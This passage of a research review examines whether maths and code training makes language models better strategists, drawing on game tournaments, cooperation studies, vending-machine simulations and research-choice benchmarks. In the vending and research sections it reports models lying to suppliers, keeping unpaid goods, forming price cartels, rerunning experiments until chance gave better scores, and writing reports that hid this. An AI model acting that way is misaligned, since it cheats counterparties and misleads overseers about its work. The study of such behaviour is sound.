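| Noughts and crosses | 40 | 31 | 23 | 78 | 38 |
| Who's the Spy | 25 | 18 | 27 | 33 | 37 |

Mathematics training did not improve the model's results in any of the games. In the two games against an opponent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model succeeded in 65 of 200 rounds before the training and 49 of 200 after it, a fall of 8 percentage points (95% interval −17 to +1). The fall could be due to chance, but a large benefit is very unlikely. The training had raised the model's mathematics score by only about 4 points, so there was little new skill to transfer.

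A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned more mathematics and improved at all three games. Its score rose from 17.2% to 43.2% on MATH500, from 7% to 21% on the matrix game, from 1% to 4% at noughts and crosses, and from 2% to 9% at Who's the Spy. Part of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the right format, since before training the model scored 27.6% on SocialIQA, a three-option test where guessing would score about 33%.

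Training the 7B model on games did not reliably improve its mathematics either. Its mathematics score rose by 3.6 points after training on matrix games and fell by 4.8 after training on noughts and crosses. Unlike SPIRAL's main models, this one had already been instruction-tuned, so it had less unused ability for the training to bring out. Even transfer between games was unreliable. Training on noughts and crosses improved the model's play in both of the other games, but training on matrix games made it worse at noughts and crosses.

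Lyu and colleagues trained a 7B model on mathematics and all three games, using what they say is a better way of alternating between the tasks. The model averaged 57.4 on four broader tests, 4 points above the untrained model's 53.4, and two-thirds of that gain came from a test of writing sentences with given words. They report a much larger gain over training on mathematics alone, for which they give an average of 42.0, but the four mathematics-only scores in their table average 52.5.

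### Social and multi-agent tasks

One of those four tests is SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. If games taught a model to understand others, its score should rise, especially after Who's the Spy, a game about spotting an impostor. The 7B model scored 75.4% before training, 74.9% after training on Who's the Spy, 76.4% after noughts and crosses and 75.9% after mathematics. The 1.5B model scored higher after mathematics than after any single game, and its score after Who's the Spy was the lowest of the four.

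In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied whether game training makes models work better together. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. After training, the model was better at larger, related games, including a fuller form of poker and a harder version of Hanabi.

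Yuan and colleagues next put copies of the model into two existing systems, one in which models debate an answer and one in which they work on it as a team. Average scores rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in debate and from 79.1 to 82.2 in teamwork. But the tasks were mathematics problems and exam questions, and the model's average also rose by 2 points when it worked alone. Some of the gain in debate and teamwork may therefore come from better individual answers rather than better cooperation.

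The models trained on a single game show a suggestive but incomplete pattern. As expected, the two trained on competitive games did better in debate than the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game. But in teamwork, the Kuhn poker model and the Hanabi model both scored 81.5.

The most direct evidence of better cooperation comes from Yuan and colleagues' analysis of failures in debates about graduate science questions. Failures between agents, such as ignoring the other side's argument or wandering off the task, fell by 11.5%, while formatting errors and similar problems fell by about 7%. A model that has learned from games to pay attention to the other player's last move might well pay more attention to the other debater's last argument. However, no model in these experiments had to bargain with a person or keep a partner's trust, and a model could debate algebra well without being good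 at either.

### A champion that plays only Stratego

Far stronger strategic play is possible without language. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew 4 and lost 1. *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

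Ataraxos started with no knowledge of how to play well and learned from 163 million games against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. A third estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program can generate many possible boards and play each one forward before choosing a move. The training cost less than $8,000. Players who faced Ataraxos noticed that its pieces were hard to read, that it made bluffs humans considered too risky, and that it defended stubbornly when it was behind.

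Stratego requires planning under uncertainty against an expert who is trying to win, and Ataraxos does this better than any human. But it cannot apply the skill to a contract or an equation, because its only input is a Stratego board and its only output is a Stratego move. Sokota and colleagues used the same design for Hanabi, *dou dizhu* (a Chinese card game) and a Stratego variant with eight pieces a side, but they built and trained a separate system for each. The method also depends on a fast and accurate simulator, which nobody has for most business negotiations.

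So strategic skill does not require language, and a program can excel at one strategic game without being a general strategist. A language model can at least attempt a new task, because pretraining has taught it to handle poker hands, equations and contracts alike as text. SPIRAL's training used only about 51,000 samples, while Ataraxos played roughly three thousand times as many games. So few samples provide very little practice for learning strategy from scratch, but they may be enough to get a pretrained model to use reasoning it had already learned from text.

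## Frontier models in strategy games they have not seen

The experiments on small models show the effects of a known kind of training, but small models play most games badly. The strongest models play much better, but they are awkward to test. Their training data includes a great deal about chess and poker, so good play at a famous game may partly reflect recall. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a program that generates new card games on demand.

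Each game has two players who hold hidden cards and bet chips, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The program varies the deck, the betting and the scoring, and adds features such as auctions or rounds in which both players choose at once. It accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidate games, rejecting those that ran too long or favoured one seat too much. The researchers then picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

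### A game with eight cards

One of the 50 games uses only a ten, jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Both players start with ten chips, put three into the pot and receive three cards. Certain hands give a player a secret role and a look at one of the opponent's cards. In the first round of betting, players can stake any amount. Before the second round, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of losing a chip for it, and then both draw another card. Depending on the cards, players may also secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff", or swap cards. The hand with the higher total wins the pot, but a pair of jacks adds three points and each king subtracts three.

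Poker habits are misleading in this game. A king is worth 13 − 3 = 10, the same as a ten, and two jacks (11 + 11 + 3 = 25) are worth more than two queens (24). A player who thinks one step ahead will not risk a chip on the peek before the second round, because once both players have drawn, all eight cards are in their hands and each can work out the other's hand by elimination.

### Strength in chips per game

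Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Every match was a single deal, and the models played in pairs of deals with the seats swapped. They could not remember earlier deals and did not know which model they were facing. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated each model's strength from this equation:

margin = strength of one model − strength of the other + luck

The margin is the chips one player gains minus the chips the other gains, so winning 3 chips from the opponent counts as 6. The twelve strengths add up to zero, so a strength of +0.5 is half a chip better than the average for this group. For example, GPT-6 Astra's predicted margin over Llama 3.3 70B is 0.72 − (−2.56) = 3.28 chips, and its actual average over 160 pairs of deals was 3.20.

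| Model | Strength, all 50 games (95% interval) | Strength, eight games highest in temporal contingency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) | +1.73 (1.19 to 2.33) |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) | +1.39 (1.08 to 1.74) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) | +0.80 (−0.19 to 1.67) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) | +1.00 (0.73 to 1.25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) | +0.54 (0.18 to 0.93) |
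| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) | +1.22 (0.64 to 1.80) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 (0.08 to 0.25) | +0.14 (−0.16 to 0.47) |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | −0.26 (−0.58 to 0.06) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 (−0.22 to −0.06) | −0.46 (−0.76 to −0.14) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 (−0.56 to −0.39) | −1.15 (−1.45 to −0.87) |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 (−0.64 to −0.47) | −1.43 (−1.74 to −1.10) |
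| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) | −3.52 (−3.94 to −3.11) |

The order of the top four is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined in September, after the other nine had played, and each met only three to five opponents, so their intervals are wide.

### When the best move depends on what comes later

The last column of the table covers the games with the most temporal contingency, the degree to which the best move depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. To measure it, Shadarevian and colleagues had simple programs play each available move under many possible futures, which differed in the hidden cards and in both players' later choices. The definition is:

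temporal contingency = variance due to moves doing better in some futures than in others / total variance of the payoffs

Suppose that a player can bet or check, and that two futures are equally likely:

| | Future 1 | Future 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Game A, bet | +4 | −2 |
| Game A, check | +2 | −4 |
| Game B, bet | +4 | −4 |
| Game B, check | 0 | 0 |

In game A, betting is two chips better in both futures, so the player can ignore which future will occur and the score is 0. In game B, betting is four chips better in one future and four chips worse in the other. The four payoffs in game B have a variance of 8. Half of it arises because the first future is better on average, and the other half because the better move depends on the future, so the score is 0.5.

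When the researchers divided the 50 games into thirds by this measure, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the lowest third, 3.0 in the middle and 5.0 in the highest. Higher stakes explain part of the increase. On the eight hardest games by a related measure, the gap is 1.7 times as large as on all 50, but only 1.35 times as large after adjusting for payoff size.

Planning is the obvious explanation for the rest, but the measure does not isolate it. A game in which the player guesses the result of a hidden coin toss would get the maximum score of 1, although planning is useless there. The models' written reasoning provides better evidence. Another model scored it from 0 to 3 for how far ahead the players looked. Each extra point was associated with a gain that was 0.93 chips larger in the third of games with the most temporal contingency than in the others. This is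 only an association, but we would expect it if the stronger models win these games by planning.

### Playing against a perfect opponent

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, meaning they found an equilibrium for each, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The best a player can do against equilibrium play, averaged over both seats, is break even. Five frontier models roughly broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, with an interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

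Breaking even is slightly easier than playing the equilibrium, which often requires choosing at random between moves. The models, like the footballers in the laboratory, did not randomize correctly. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same situation ten times, it varied its answer in only 9% of the situations that call for randomness. A perfect opponent could have gained only about 0.02 chips per deal from this predictability.

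### A board game, a market and a negotiation

The researchers also built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a market in which two firms compete repeatedly, and a negotiation over a four-part contract. One card game gives players secret objectives and ends with accusations, as social deduction games do. Ten of the models played all six games. The models' order in each game had a rank correlation between 0.66 and 0.88 with the original leaderboard (1 would mean exactly the same order), and the average over the six games had a correlation of 0.95.

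Perhaps better models are simply better at everything. To check, Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer. Among these ten models, LMArena scores have a rank correlation of about 0.72 with both the original leaderboard and the new games. A partial correlation removes what the two sets of games share with LMArena:

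partial correlation = (0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90

The interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because ten models is a small sample. A high correlation is also easy to get here because the models fall into two clear groups, five frontier models and five much weaker ones. An ordering that separated the two groups but was random within each would have an average correlation of 0.76 with the leaderboard. Any agreement beyond that comes from the order within each group, and the five frontier models are mostly too close in strength to rank with confidence.

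LMArena is also not the most useful comparison for the question of mathematics and code, because it measures which replies people like, and a model can be excellent at algebra without scoring well on that. The researchers did not report a partial correlation controlling for mathematics and programming scores, which would show whether strategic skill is more than general problem-solving.

The negotiation results show that claiming value and creating it are different skills. Models ranked higher on the leaderboard earned more for themselves (rank correlation 0.82), but leaderboard rank was less closely correlated with the total value of the deals for both sides (0.54). With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

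### How far this supports transfer

The tournament gives good evidence that strategic skill in language models is broad. Models that do well at new betting games also tend to do well in a new market or negotiation, whereas chess Grandmasters showed little sign of such breadth in laboratory games. Memory of poker doesn't explain this, since the models' rankings were just as consistent in games unlike the two standard forms of simplified poker.

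But newer models did not always do better. Claude Fable 5.1 scored +0.45, the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet finished 0.08 chips ahead when the two played each other. If Anthropic gave the newer model more training on mathematics and code, as seems likely, the extra training produced no visible gain in average strength.

Fable and Sonnet may have tied because near-perfect play leaves little room to improve. On the easiest third of the solved games, frontier models chose a best move 98% of the time. Fable did look stronger where there was more room, scoring +1.22 on the games with the most temporal contingency, compared with +0.54 for Sonnet, although the intervals overlap. Sonnet also ran at its maximum reasoning effort and Fable at "high", which may have hidden some of the improvement. Yet GPT-6 Astra beat Fable by an average of 0.84 chips over 100 pairs of deals, so Fable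 had probably not reached the limit. The tie is weak evidence against transfer, and strengthening it would take many more deals on hard games.

Reasoning about the opponent is another part of strategic agency, but models that considered the opponent more in their written reasoning did not win measurably more chips, even in games where the opponent's identity mattered most. In a three-card game, GPT-6 Astra worked out the textbook strategy, which includes bluffing with the jack 9 times in 13. Llama called every bet, so each bluff against it lost six chips, and Astra's strength on that game was −0.95. GPT-5.4 did better by assuming that other models would not bluff, which was usually true.

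This doesn't show that the models can't reason about opponents, because a single deal against an unknown player gives them almost nothing to reason from. When models were told exactly how a programmed opponent would play, their margin rose by 0.72 chips, and the frontier models exploited that opponent almost perfectly. A match of a hundred deals against the same player would be a better test, because the models would have a chance to learn how that player plays.

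### What a tournament cannot show about the cause

The laboratories do not disclose how much mathematics, code or anything else they train their models on. The models at the top of the table differ from those at the bottom in size, age, pretraining data and probably every later stage of training. The laboratories may also have trained some of them directly on games or negotiations. Any of these differences could explain the better play, so the ranking does not show that training on mathematics and code caused it.

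Shadarevian and colleagues compared models with themselves at low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning raised the margin in all four model families, by between 0.06 and 0.53 chips, but only one gain was statistically significant. This comparison holds the training constant, so it measures the effect of thinking for longer. To measure the effect of the training, a laboratory would have to repeat Lyu and colleagues' comparison using trained and untrained copies of a frontier model.

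### Payoff tables without names

Much smaller models can fail at very simple games when the games have no familiar names. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, tables of random payoffs and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. The paper scored each answer by its exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by departing from it.

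In the penalty-kick example from the laboratory games, if both players choose each side with equal probability, the kicker could raise the scoring rate to 80% by changing strategy, or the goalkeeper could cut it to 70%. Nie and colleagues divide the 10-point difference between these rates by twice the range of payoffs, 2 × (90 − 50) = 80, which gives an exploitability of 0.125. An answer needed an exploitability below 0.10 to succeed, so this one would narrowly fail.

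The model got four attempts at each game, and the best one counted:

| Player | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games | 7×7 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
| Always choosing the option with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Model trained to imitate solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | 85% | 66% | 37% | 18% |

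Before training, the model did worse than a very simple rule, although it answered correctly when a game had a well-known name. Some failures may come from the format, since the model had to answer with lists of probabilities. A larger Qwen model produced a readable answer only 8% of the time.

Both kinds of training used only 2×2 and 3×3 games, so the gains on larger games are near transfer. These gains are also less reliable than they appear in the table. The imitating model solved 33% of the 5×5 games when given one attempt, and the three reinforcement-learning runs solved 58%, 40% and 14% when given four. Success at 12×12 was close to zero unless the extra rows and columns were options that no sensible player would choose. The imitating model solved 95% of those padded games, so it had learned to ignore bad options and solve the small game that remained.

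The reward in this experiment came from a checker, as in RLVR, but the problems were strategic. Training on equilibrium problems can teach a model to find equilibria, at least in small games. Nobody trained a copy of the model on ordinary mathematics for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether that training would have helped.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then move at the same time, so it requires much more reasoning about other players than a single deal of cards does. In a test described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model. Larger models generally scored higher. The two best were OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, which does not, so a 2025 model did not need long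 reasoning to play well. But because all six opponents were the same fairly weak model, the test is weak evidence of how these models would fare against skilled negotiators.

### Whether reasoning models cooperate less

Researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma to study models' aims as well as their skill. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. A public goods game extends this problem to a group. In one version, four players can contribute points to a pool, which is doubled and split equally. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the giver, so a player scores most by keeping everything.

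Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models that reason before answering with similar models that do not. Each played each game 100 times, with no later rounds:

| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
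| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

Cooperation fell in every row, but by widely varying amounts. Claude's fell only slightly when it started to reason, so reasoning does not necessarily make a model act selfishly. Training may not have caused even the large falls. When Li and Shirado instructed GPT-4o to work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation dropped from 96% to 33% without further training. It may simply have calculated that keeping the points earns a higher score.

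Defecting in a single round is the standard choice for a player who cares only about points, so it could just as easily reflect better calculation as a new motive. Defecting is harder to justify over many rounds. Groups of four o1 models averaged 740 points over ten rounds, while groups of four GPT-4o models averaged 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners but lowered the group's total.

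Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a game where players could also pay to reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens, the conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest strategist in the card games, contributed the most. But all the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the company's other training choices could explain the difference. One of them, o3-mini, contributed more when it reasoned for longer, going from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

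The difference almost disappears in a larger and more recent set of repeated games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Three pairs among them allow a comparison with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%).

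The developer mattered more. Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies were putting more effort into reasoning over this period, so if training on checkable problems reliably made models uncooperative, Google's should have become less cooperative too.

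*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) reports how three newer reasoning models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time overall, about as often as Claude 3.5 had. But they cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with one who tried to exploit them. They also understood the rules better. In a similar-looking game where cooperating is best for everyone, including the player, they always cooperated, while older models did so about 60% of the time. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in much more than reasoning.

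The last round shows motive most clearly because the partner can no longer retaliate. After 19 rounds with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated. Gemini always cooperated when its partner had a good reputation, and did so less reliably when the reputation was bad. All three models reason before they answer, so something else in their training must explain these differences.

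## Frontier models running businesses and choosing research

Tests of running a business or choosing research cover parts of strategic agency that games leave out, above all judging which product or idea is worth pursuing. The work can also take months, and a bad decision may do no visible damage until long afterwards, whereas a card game or a round of the prisoner's dilemma ends quickly and has rules that determine who won.

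### A vending machine for a year

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. They kept each step very simple so that the test would measure whether a model could keep working sensibly for a long time. The models often did worse as a run went on.

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves goods from storage into the vending machine. The run ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait and switch, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

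These are some of the average final balances, including the ones that Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added in September:

| Model | Balance after a year (nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

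The best models no longer break down during a run. They use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling or by finding better suppliers. But Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000, which is four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, ranked only 12th. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier closed and took customers' complaints for test questions. It also negotiated weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. If the suspicion made it timid, its score understates how well it would run a real vending machine.

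Several models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for. Dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra came first and never lied. The models' instructions said that only the final bank balance would count, so they were using dishonest means to reach an assigned goal, which doesn't show that they had goals of their own.

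*AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a similar test, points out that a final balance gives little information about why a model did well. Contests between models at the same location show more about how they treat rivals. In one such contest, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The two Opus models come from the same company and are close in age, so a model's conduct towards rivals can change a great deal without a matching change in skill.

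### A real shop, a staff market and fifteen start-ups

Anthropic tried a similar job with real customers in the first half of 2025, when a modified version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, that the model once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The model quickly found suppliers of unusual products, but the first *Project Vend* report concluded that Anthropic would not hire it to run a vending business.

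The shop became profitable in a second phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes this to newer models and better tools, and reports that manipulation by customers and legal problems were still serious obstacles. Because the model and the tools changed together, the profit doesn't show how much the model's judgement improved.

Andon Labs had similar trouble with its real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Some of the 2026 models in the simulation have the opposite fault and refuse most refunds. They may be tougher because of better training or because they were instructed to care only about the balance.

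Models did better at single negotiations. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a one-week market the company ran, in which Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings for them. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total. Agents running on Opus, the stronger model, sold items for $2.68 more on average than agents on the smaller Haiku, and bought them for $2.45 less. Each advantage was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $22. The employees with the weaker agents did not clearly notice the disadvantage.

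Claude handled the market reasonably well, while the first shop failed. One possible reason is that a deal over a used item ends when the two sides agree, whereas a shopkeeper who sells too cheaply has less cash to restock with and may teach customers to ask for discounts. Another is that the market's agents dealt with one another, while the shop's customers included employees who enjoyed tricking Claude.

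Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, unlike those two experiments, requires models to come up with their own businesses and try to make a profit from them in the real world. Their ideas include same-day funeral programmes, overnight translation and a service called Santa Picked Up. In early December 2026, all fifteen businesses were losing money. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and the business with the smallest loss, $18, had made no sales.

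Ten of the fifteen businesses had no customers, so these results give no evidence yet that models good at mathematics can recognise a good business idea. The losses are harder to judge, because most human start-ups also lose money at first and nobody gave human founders the same budget for comparison.

### Freelance projects and office work

Freelance work is less open-ended because a client supplies the goal. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how much of this work AI agents can do. It contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

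The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. When it announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is a very large gain in thirteen months, but most of the projects still fall below a professional's standard. Fable 5.2 produced acceptable freelance work about twice as often as Astra, but Astra led the vending test and Fable came 12th. If one general ability to get things done decided both results, the two models should have ranked more similarly.

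Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting about two-thirds of the marking criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

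In 2025, the research group METR compared models across several fields and found that their abilities already varied widely by type of work. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Leading models could handle tasks of about an hour or more in many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen. METR's main measure has risen quickly since. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts it at about 30 seconds in 2022 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. But most of the tasks behind that measure involve software, so we can't assume that models can handle equally long tasks in running a shop.

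### Choosing experiments

Research requires choosing a problem, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the last two with eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or five days have passed.

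Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two for each task, and took the best attempt on each task as the human standard. They compared models with it using this ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

The multiplier measures speed, not the quality of the final results. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. Models still had weaknesses as scientists. In the best human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

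*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable's method produced no improvement. Both models reran almost identical training until a run scored better by chance, and Fable's reasoning described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups hid most of this and made old ideas sound new.

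Three newer attempts suggest that a shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original, even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper.

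The comparison with SDPO is demanding. Researchers published SDPO because it worked, and many human teams with 3,000 hours of chip time would also have found nothing as good. TasteVal's experts, by contrast, had to accept whatever results they got within the limits. A fairer version of Epoch's test would give several human teams the same budget and starting code.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research proposals before any experiment has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. A model then saw two proposals and had to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would give 50% on average, but on a test this short it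 would reach 60% about one time in 25, so the best of many models could get there by luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. Researchers at first agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only confident judgements, and to 77% after the team also dropped pairs with similar scores. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that models had no such chance to discuss and revise. Baig and colleagues replied that varying how long a model reasons is a fairer way to give it more thought.

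A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have preferred the wrong ones. Failing to predict their preferences is weaker evidence of bad judgement than choosing an experiment that fails. Still, *rTaste* (2026), a review of this field, cites a second study in which automated judges only partly reproduced experts' preferences. It also cites work showing that models can predict which of two published ideas will do better on a benchmark. Models may therefore be better at forecasting a measurable result than at judging whether a question is worth asking.

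### How quickly the answer comes back

The research tests differ in what a model learns about its choices while it can still change them:

| Test | Feedback during the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A reliable score, usually in under ten minutes once an experiment is finished | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| TasteVal with the scoring method hidden | None, unless the model builds its own measure | Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 |
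| Epoch AI's test | Scores noisy enough for repeated runs to look like progress | 15% of the human method's gain |
| TASTE | None | 60% agreement, against 77% for researchers |

When ideas can be scored quickly, testing many of them makes up for their being mediocre. If one idea in ten works, someone who can test twenty has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9²⁰), while someone who can test only three has a 27% chance. Someone choosing between two proposals gets only one attempt. Verifiable-reward training allows many scored attempts, so a model could well have learned from it to search efficiently when a score is available, without learning to judge an idea that it can't test.

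The hidden-score experiment is the most direct evidence for this explanation because it kept the research problems the same. Opus 4.5 also lost more than half its efficiency. But Jaffe and Sherburn used only four tasks in this version, neither fall was statistically significant, and the human experts in their comparison had seen the scores. Humans might also have slowed down without them.

Other tests also suggest that models do better on work that is easy to check than on open-ended work. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, where progress is easy to measure, Prime Intellect found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, using ingredients similar to ones already in the literature. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes 25 research challenges in which agents must develop their own experiments and measures of success, and all five models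 fell below the target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies.

Originality may matter as well as feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal. None contained a newly invented component, and most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts invented nothing either, so a high score in TasteVal evidently didn't require invention, whereas invention was the entire task in Epoch's test.

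### Weak transfer or uneven training

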